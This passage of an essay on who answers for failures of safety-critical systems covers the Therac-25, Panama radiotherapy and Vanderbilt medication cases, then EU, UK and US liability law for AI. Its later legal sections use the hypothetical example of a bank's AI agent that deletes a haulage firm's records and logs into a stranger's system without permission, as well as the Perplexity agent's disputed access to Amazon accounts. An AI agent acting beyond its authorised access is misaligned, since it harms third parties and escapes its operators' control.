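| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | A woman received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads and would have needed a new hip, but died of her cancer | It suspected a faulty switch and changed the design |
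| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | A woman developed striped burns on her hip | It wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused them |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | A man received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads and died five months later | It said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | A man received an overdose to the head and died three weeks later | It confirmed a software fault after the hospital's physicist had reproduced it |
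| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | A man received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 and died in April | It found a different software fault |

In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" to try again, and the same thing happened until the machine suspended treatment after the fifth pause. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the switches that detected the turntable's position and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

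This claim influenced the response to the next accident, at Yakima. Staff looked for other causes of the burns and X-rayed the patient's heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed the burns came from an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement. AECL also told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the injury at Hamilton and had received notice of a lawsuit over the one at Marietta.

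The Tyler operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes that an operator finished during that time. The machine moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the much stronger beam meant for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, because the sensors could not measure so much radiation. The operator pressed "P", and the machine fired again as the patient was trying to get off the table. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

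After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only if they edited the data quickly, as an experienced operator would. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At a training centre in Chicago, the error blew fuses whenever new students used the machine. Leveson and Turner point out that it was only a nuisance there because the interlocks prevented the beam from turning on. This is unusually direct evidence of the protection AECL gave up when it removed the interlocks from the Therac-25.

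The last accident had a different cause, a counter that the software used to decide whether to check the turntable. The counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and if the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check. AECL's quality manager said that changes the company had planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented the overdose.

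### What the regulators did

Canada's radiation regulator was the first to demand changes to the "P" key. In November 1985 it told AECL to make the machine end a treatment after certain dose faults, rather than let operators continue. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. A consultant, the regulator and later the Hamilton clinic's lawyer also asked for an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not fit one. AECL had still not met the regulator's requests when the first Tyler patient received his second burst of radiation.

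The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let AECL sell the machine after AECL notified it that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA did not require full approval. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), full approval has protected manufacturers from many lawsuits. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The FDA first heard about what had happened in Tyler from the Texas health department.

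On 15 April 1986 AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the switch, without explaining why. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. It declared the machine defective and ordered AECL to write again. Like the directive that the Federal Aviation Administration issued after the Lion Air crash, the letter gave users an instruction without the information they needed to understand the risk.

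AECL sent its first correction plan in June 1986 and revised it five times over the next 13 months. The FDA repeatedly asked for a test plan and a description of the software. After the second Yakima accident, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The final plan added interlocks, an independent sensor for the turntable, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. It also required operators to re-enter all the data after any dose fault before continuing.

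Some hospitals had already fitted extra safety devices. AECL called one of these, at a Vancouver clinic, redundant. At a meeting in 1987, it refused to let hospitals see its source code. Leveson and Turner credit users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond. Hospitals could stop treating patients with the machine, but they lacked the information to know they should. AECL had some of that information, and only AECL could change the software.

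AECL faced lawsuits over at least some of the injuries. The Marietta patient sued the hospital, AECL and the company that serviced the machine. That case and the lawsuit over the second Yakima accident both ended in settlements, so lawyers never questioned the programmer under oath.

Leveson and Turner regard the user interface as a side issue, and the accidents support that view. Operators repeated the exposure by pressing the "P" key in Hamilton and in the first Tyler accident, but the second Tyler patient died after a single exposure. Better error messages would have made some injuries less severe, but an interlock would have prevented them. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson's *The Therac-25* reported that where equipment still has hardware backups, software often controls them.

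### Panama: getting round a software limit

The National Cancer Institute in Panama City treated about 1,100 people with radiotherapy in 2000. It had two physicists, an assistant and one working machine for external treatment, which ran from six in the morning until nine at night. The physicists used a program from the American company Multidata to calculate how long each treatment should last. Doctors protected healthy organs with metal blocks, and the physicists traced the outline of each block into the program. The program accepted no more than four blocks when it also calculated the dose across the body.

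One doctor wanted to use five blocks. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that the program accepted several blocks traced as if they were one. To do this, they drew one loop around the inner edges of all the blocks and then another around the outer edges.

According to the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the program calculated the correct treatment time if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the correct time if they ran in the same direction. It gave no warning of the error, and its diagram looked the same as when the user had entered everything properly. Because the new method was quicker, the staff used it even for patients who needed only four blocks.

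They used it for 28 patients. The cancer institute treated 478 people for pelvic cancers in the same period, according to *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*. In November 2000 doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to check the treatment plans. The physicists found no mistake, because their checks compared the paperwork with the computer's results and assumed the results were right. They discovered the problem in March 2001.

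By the time the IAEA's team arrived at the end of May, eight of the 28 patients had died. The team judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths. It attributed one to cancer and lacked the information to decide about the other two. It expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal.

The program accepted at most four blocks, and the physicists had a medical reason for wanting more. Although the limit was not designed as a safety lock, it kept users within the methods that the manufacturer had described. Once the physicists went outside those methods, they were relying on a calculation that nobody had tested.

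### Who answered for the Panama overdoses

The IAEA expressly declined to assign responsibility. Its findings nevertheless show that each party could have prevented the harm or reduced it:

- The physicists could have calculated one treatment time by hand, or measured the dose in a tank of water, before using the new method on patients.
- The hospital had no written treatment procedures and no rule that anyone had to test a new one. Its managers were also responsible for the workload.
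- Multidata could have made the program reject the combined outlines or display a warning. Its manual did not explain how to trace the blocks.
- Panama's radiation regulator had received the radiotherapy department's application for authorisation in 1997 and still had not granted it, but the department went on treating patients.

The regulator had repeatedly asked the hospital for its safety and quality procedures, and in October 2000 it began disciplinary action. An outside audit took place in February 2001, while patients were receiving the overdoses. Nobody had told the auditors about the new method, and there was no written procedure for them to read, so they tested the program with one block and found it accurate.

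The physicists received the criminal penalties. In 2004 a Panamanian court convicted two of them of manslaughter and sentenced them to four years in prison. Multidata had accepted an American court order in 2003 that barred it from making and selling its planning software until it met the FDA's quality rules.

The physicists did control one important precaution, a manual calculation that would have revealed an error of 100%. The IAEA regards such a check as a basic part of radiotherapy, so it is reasonable that the physicists should answer for leaving it out. But convicting two employees does little to correct the program, the hospital's procedures or the regulator's failure to enforce its demands. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, also concentrated on users at first. Its *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) reminded hospitals to make sure that planning systems produced the doses doctors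 had ordered, but imposed no new requirements.

### Vanderbilt: an override that staff used every day

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain injury at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Before a scan, a doctor prescribed her a sedative, Versed. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get it from an automated cabinet that normally gave nurses access only to the drugs on a patient's list.

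Vaught typed "VE" but did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, then typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected Murphey with it and left her to wait for the scan. By the time staff discovered the mistake, Murphey was brain-dead.

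Federal inspectors found that the override also removed the red warning box that the screen normally showed beside vecuronium, according to Relias Media's *Nurse's Criminal Conviction Could Chill Safety Investigations*. The hospital listed such drugs as high-risk but had no specific precaution to stop a nurse from taking one through the override.

Accounts differ on how much nurses needed the override. Vaught told the state nursing board that they used it every day, even to get a bag of fluids, and that the hospital had told them to because a new records system was causing delays. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former colleague, testifying for the prosecution, confirmed that there were delays and that nurses could override the cabinets to avoid them. But the hospital's medication safety officer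 testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks earlier. In any case, Versed was on Murphey's list, as a University of Florida summary (2022) notes, so Vaught could have found it without an override if she had searched for its generic name.

### One conviction

Prosecutors called the override reckless and argued that Vaught had also ignored several warnings afterwards. One was that vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed before use, while Versed is a liquid. They also accused her of failing to monitor Murphey after the injection. One prosecutor said she was worse than a drunk driver, because it was as if she had driven with her eyes closed.

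Vaught admitted the mistake from the beginning. She told the nursing board that she had been complacent and distracted, and had missed several chances to check the drug. Her lawyer argued that an honest mistake was not a crime and that she was a scapegoat for the hospital's problems. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*. She had already lost her job and her nursing licence. The judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction if she met the conditions, as KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports.

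The hospital was not punished. It had not reported the error to state or federal regulators, as the law required, and the death certificate gave the cause of death as natural. In January 2018 it settled with Murphey's family on terms that barred them from speaking publicly about the death. The authorities learned of the error from an anonymous tip that October. Federal inspectors then made a surprise visit, and the hospital had to submit a plan of correction, according to a timeline from UT Law CLE.

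The state health department concluded that Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". A state investigator testified that the department took no action against Vanderbilt because its lawyer believed it could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence. The department also decided at first not to discipline Vaught, but later revoked her licence. The criminal investigation examined only her error, not what the hospital or its other employees had done.

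The companies that make the cabinets faced pressure to change them, but no penalties. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit organisation, had already called for cabinets to require more letters in a search, and it renewed the call after Vaught's case became public. Two letters were too few to separate Versed from vecuronium, but three would have been enough. The institute recommends five, because few cabinets contain two drugs that share their first five letters. KFF Health News reports that another hospital employee confused the same two drugs within weeks of Vaught's arrest.

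BD, one of the two largest manufacturers, raised its default to three letters in 2019 and planned to raise it to five in 2022. Hospitals could still turn the feature off, and a BD spokesman said it was "ultimately up to the health care system to configure safety settings", according to Daily Nurse. The Advisory Board (2022) reports that the other large manufacturer, Omnicell, offered a five-letter search that hospitals had to turn on, so many probably never used it. A chain of 21 hospitals that turned it on found that nurses' spelling mistakes sometimes caused delays.

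If a lock is optional, the manufacturer has a good defense when something goes wrong, because it can say that the hospital chose not to use the lock. That defense is fair if the hospital knows the risk and can tolerate the delay. It is weaker if the manufacturer knows from accidents elsewhere that its default setting is dangerous.

### Why people bypass locks, and who gets the blame

People learn to get past a lock that often stops ordinary work. Suppose a radiotherapy machine pauses 40 times a day and one pause in 10,000 signals a real danger. An operator working 250 days a year would meet about one dangerous pause a year, and pressing "P" would be harmless the other 9,999 times. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the dangerous pause, the operator cannot be expected to recognise it. The same would be true of someone who spends all day approving an AI agent's actions through identical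 prompts.

At that point the lock has largely stopped controlling the risk, but it still records who chose to continue by pressing the key or using the override. It is much harder for investigators to find out who decided that the machine should pause so often, or why a hospital tolerated a cabinet that nurses regularly had to bypass. The blame can then fall on an operator who had little control over the system, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

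The three cases fit this pattern to different degrees:

| Case | Why people bypassed the restriction | What they could still have done | What would have worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Frequent faults that had seemed harmless | Very little, since the screen showed a low dose | Interlocks that did not depend on the software |
| Panama | A doctor wanted a fifth block | Checked the calculation by hand | A program that rejected untested entries |
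| Vanderbilt | The search failed, and overrides were routine | Read the label and monitored the patient | A longer search, and separate storage for paralysing drugs |

The Vanderbilt case is the clearest example of unequal consequences, since prosecutors used the override against Vaught, a nurse, while her employer went unpunished. But Vaught still had some control, because she was holding the drug and could have read its name. The case against her would have been much weaker if the override had been her only mistake. In Panama, the court punished people for omitting a check they could have made. The Therac-25 operators had the least control, and plaintiffs sued companies and hospitals.

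Overrides are sometimes necessary, because a nurse may need a drug within seconds, before a pharmacist can approve it. Experts who discussed Vaught's case in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* accepted that overrides are common, but said that vecuronium should not have been easy to obtain even with one. A cabinet could release fluids readily but require a second nurse's approval for a paralysing drug. The hospital would then have fewer overrides to examine, and each would be better evidence about the person who used it.

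Punishing the person who used the override can also make the next accident harder to prevent. After the verdict, the American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting mistakes would discourage nurses from reporting them. It offered no figures, and the effect is hard to measure. But Hager found the fault in the Therac-25 only because the operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed and was willing to tell him.

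### How the FDA divides duties for AI-enabled devices

The FDA now regulates many devices that use AI, such as programs that check brain scans for signs of a stroke. The manufacturer has most of the duties. It must satisfy the FDA about the device before selling it, control the quality of its design and production, and report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Hospitals and doctors decide when to use the device, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

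AI complicates this arrangement because manufacturers want to keep improving their models after the FDA has reviewed them. A significant change to a device normally requires a new review. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new review.

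For example, the manufacturer of the stroke program might plan to retrain its model on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to detect at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of scans, without raising more false alarms. If the new version failed this test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply to the FDA again.

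This is a form of delegation, like the one that let Boeing's employees make safety findings for the aviation regulator. The main safeguard is that the FDA agrees to the limits and tests in advance. MCAS became more dangerous because Boeing greatly increased its power after the first assessment. Under a plan with firm limits, Boeing would have had to take such a change back to the regulator. The FDA had to ask for something similar in 1986, when AECL did not intend to repeat its tests each time it modified the Therac-25's software. But the safeguard depends on the quality of the tests, which the manufacturer proposes.

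A 2016 law excludes from these rules certain software, including some AI, that makes recommendations to health professionals, as long as they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. Where it applies, the doctor is the main safeguard, which works only if the doctor has the time and knowledge to disagree. A doctor who lacks either is in the same double bind as the bank's clerk.

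The FDA also depends on hospitals to report what goes wrong. A 1990 law requires them to report deaths linked to a device to both the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries at least to the manufacturer. The Therac-25 left burns that doctors could see, even if they did not understand them. But if a program wrongly marks a scan as clear, the error may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and the hospital may never realise it has a device failure to report.

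## Who answers for an AI system's risks under current law and contracts?

Safety laws, liability law and contracts can each make a different party responsible for an AI system's risks. Safety laws give developers and operators duties, which regulators enforce mostly with fines. Liability law may also make them compensate the people they injure, and a contract may then pass that cost to another company. AI law has no equivalent to the rule in nuclear law that usually makes one party, the operator, pay for an accident.

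### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring staff or judging loan applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test and document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents after the sale.

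Article 26 gives the operator fewer duties. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people who have the training and authority to do it. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months and check that any input data it controls are suitable. The requirement that overseers have authority would help someone like the bank's clerk, who had to approve two hundred deletions an hour, if her employer's system were high-risk.

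Under Article 25, an operator becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The bank's invoice agent is probably not high-risk. But if the bank began using it to decide which people get loans, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the longer list of duties.

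The original developer would then have to give the bank the information and technical access it needed to comply. But the developer does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a usage policy could therefore leave the bank with a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. The bank does, however, decide whether to use the agent for loans.

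Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and most AI agents. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

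A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can also become its provider. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest treating the firm as a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵, which very few companies could afford. Even then, the firm would answer only for its modification. Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because a short round of extra training can remove many of a model's safeguards. But the threshold prevents the original developer's duties from passing to every customer that adapts a model.

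The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claimants have to rely on product liability or on each country's general law.

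### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its rule of strict liability for defective products. It defines software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse, and whether it can keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice that AI makes mistakes would not be enough. If a product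 is meant only to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so supports finding it defective. A court might apply the same reasoning to a filter that fails to block an agent's harmful actions.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers harm caused by a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, a court might regard the advice as the result of defective software or as mere information. This problem is less likely to arise with an agent that deletes files, because the software itself does the damage.

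### The manufacturer's control test

The 1985 directive gave manufacturers a defence if a defect had probably arisen after they put the product on the market. This suits a product like a ladder, which its maker no longer controls once it is sold. The new directive removes the defence for defects due to software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, as long as these are within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, directly or through another company. It also has control over modifications and components that it authorises.

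Suppose a developer starts selling a household agent in January 2027 and changes the underlying model in June. In August the change causes the agent to corrupt a family's photographs. The developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the January version was sound. It might also be liable if it had changed nothing but had failed to supply a safety update the agent needed by August, even though the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. It would have a defence if it had supplied the update and the family had not installed it.

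Control affects another defence. Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the manufacturer still controls the product, knowledge gained after the release also counts. A developer that hosts its own model will therefore find this defence harder to use once researchers have published a method for making such models misbehave.

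The test bases liability on one part of control, the power to change the product, and assumes that whoever has this power also has the information and means to use it. A small firm that can send out an update is therefore liable even if it lacks the staff to find the fault. The assumption is more realistic for large developers that run their models on their own servers.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. They can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. A substantial software update also counts as putting a new product on the market. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that an update after the new rules start to apply may therefore bring an older product under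 them. AI developers update their models often, so this could affect many systems already in use.

An operator such as the bank would count as a manufacturer only if it had built the agent for its own use, sold it under its own brand or modified it substantially. Otherwise, a claim against the bank would depend on national law, which generally requires proof of carelessness.

### What claimants have to prove

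A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In a case about AI, much of the evidence is likely to be on the developer's servers. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume some facts unless the defendant can disprove them:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
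- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage was of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what it cannot prove is at least likely.

A person injured by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof would be excessively difficult.

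Under the directive's presumption about mandatory rules, a court could presume that a high-risk system was defective if its developer sold it without the logging that the AI Act requires. But the Omnibus postponed that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest, which has probably also delayed this help for claimants.

### Who cannot claim

The directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, so the haulage firm whose records the bank's agent deleted cannot claim under it. A self-employed driver could not claim for deleted order records either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The driver could claim for deleted family photographs, unless they could be restored from a backup at no cost.

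The directive also covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work. It excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses, such as a payment that an agent sends to the wrong account. National law may allow claims for these harms on other grounds. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that software sold purely between businesses is largely outside the regime. For the bank, the developer and the haulage firm, contracts and the law of negligence matter much more.

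### Which countries have adopted the directive

Companies have no duties under a directive until national legislatures turn it into law, and all 27 EU states had until 9 December 2026 to do so. The original text covered products placed on the market after that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction extended this to products placed on the market on 9 December itself. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

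Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months to go, according to Reed Smith's count. Twelve others had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. An August update by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, lists the same three states as finished. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, lists only Hungary and Croatia. The higher count seems right, because Lithuania's parliament passed its act on 25 June, to take effect on 9 December.

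The drafts also differ, even though the directive is meant to give claimants the same protection everywhere. Germany and most other states with drafts will let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Finland will not. Finland and Sweden also propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test for when technical difficulty justifies a presumption. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, and courts may have to decide.

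### The Law Commission's proposal for the UK

The UK still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to apply the 1985 directive. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed extending the Act's strict liability to software and AI systems, no matter how a company supplies them. Its *Product liability* project page lists several other changes that resemble the EU's, including compensation for destroyed data and clearer rules on who is liable for substantially modified products.

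The Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. It would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law.

Lawyers disagree about how badly the UK needs new liability rules for AI. According to Freshfields, the Law Commission sees the potential for "liability gaps" in the current product liability regime. However, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains, and expects judges to adapt existing rules case by case. The taskforce's statement, published in July 2026, is not binding,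 according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

The taskforce's draft rejected the idea that a company could be liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee, because AI has no legal personality. An employer could still be liable if an employee used AI negligently, HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports. Under that approach, the bank could answer for the employee who left the password in a shared folder. The common law may well be able to adapt, but a claimant relying on negligence still has to prove carelessness, which is difficult without access to the developer's records.

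Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September 2026.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so most claims for compensation depend on state law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes how a claimant might argue that a company was negligent because it deployed an agent without reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known that the agent was risky. A developer or an operator could be negligent in this way.

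Claimants can also argue that the AI was a defective product. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

Companies are unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that an AI agent disobeyed them, as an employee might. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely used summary of American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, and the law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to do the same.

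California has gone further by statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another party. The law therefore seems to block one of the two defences that Monash Lens predicted, that the AI's unexpected act broke the chain of causation, but still allows the other, about foreseeability. It also does not settle how to divide liability between developer and operator, so the bank could still blame the filter and the developer could still blame the password.

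### State laws on frontier models

States have also begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

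New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws impose duties on the developer but not the operator, and injured people cannot sue over violations. The laws may still help claimants indirectly. If a developer publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, claimants can use that as evidence of carelessness.

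### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under this law over the Assistant, an AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. At users' request, the Assistant entered their password-protected Amazon accounts to find and buy products. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), that Perplexity had ignored several demands to stop.

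In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she did so because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that it made no difference whether the users had. The injunction never took effect because of higher-court stays during the appeal. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed her decision.

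The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant took screenshots of the user's browser, sent them to Perplexity's servers, and received instructions on how to navigate the site, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The judges held that the law concerns access by a person, and that this person was the user. The digital rights group EFF, which welcomed the ruling, reports that the judges did not think Perplexity's instructions gave it enough control over the Assistant for the company itself to have accessed the computers.

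Perplexity nevertheless had a good deal of control over the risk, since it could change the Assistant and knew far more about it than users did. The court interpreted one word in a statute that also creates crimes, and did not decide who should answer for AI agents in general. ZwillGen stresses that the ruling leaves open whether a developer could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. The court also left open the possibility that a developer could control an agent closely enough to "access" a computer through it. A case about an agent that runs entirely on the developer's servers, without a user's browser in between, might end differently.

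In the bank's case, the hacking law might not apply to anyone. If the law treats the operator as the one accessing a system, the bank accessed the haulage firm's ordering system without permission. But it did not intend to, and Dickinson Wright notes that computer crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. The developer would argue, as Perplexity did, that it had not accessed any system.

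### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the hacking law to AI agents, with different tests for operators and developers. The trade publication MeriTalk describes them as follows:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
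- A developer would be liable, under both civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop either of them.

The test for the developer's liability is close to negligence. Because it includes the words "had reason to know", a developer could not protect itself by not testing its agents. The developer would also answer for its own omission, whether or not a court found that it had "accessed" anything, which would fill the gap left by the Perplexity ruling.

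The operator's test is harder to interpret. A person is normally reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway. The law does not recognise an AI agent as having a state of mind, so courts would have to decide whose recklessness counts. If it must be the operator's recklessness, the bank would probably not be liable, because it did not know that the agent might log in to a stranger's system.

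Much would also depend on what "reasonable safeguards" means. By Learned Hand's test, a developer that left out the lock in the earlier example would have acted unreasonably. Having safeguards as good as other developers' might not be a sufficient defense. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

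The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November 2026. It has sponsors from both parties, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

### What contracts can and cannot change

Companies can use contracts to move the cost of an accident. Dickinson Wright quotes a large AI provider's updated commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 made customers responsible for checking outputs before relying on them. The terms generally capped each side's liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. However, both companies agreed to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over outputs.

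Suppose a small company pays a developer €40,000 a year to use its model and builds a consumer app on it. A defect in the model injures a user in the EU, and a court sets the compensation at €500,000. Under the Product Liability Directive, the app company and the developer are each liable for the full amount, and the user can collect it from either.

If the user collects from the app company, the company could normally ask the developer to reimburse it, because the defect was in the model. But if the contract caps the developer's liability at €40,000, the app company loses €460,000. If the user sues the developer instead, the cap does not reduce the user's compensation, because the directive does not allow contracts to limit what an injured person can recover. The developer might then try to recover some of the money from the app company, if the contract allowed it. The contract can therefore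 shift most of the cost from the company that controlled the defect to one that did not.

National law may restrict such clauses. The directive expressly allows small software companies to agree that a larger manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from them, but it has no similar rule for large developers. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany and Slovakia have left the small-company rule out of their draft laws, and the German government considers it unnecessary because of existing contract law. A large developer's cap could therefore be enforceable in some countries but not in others.

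Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system normally becomes the provider, but it can agree with the original provider to divide the duties differently.

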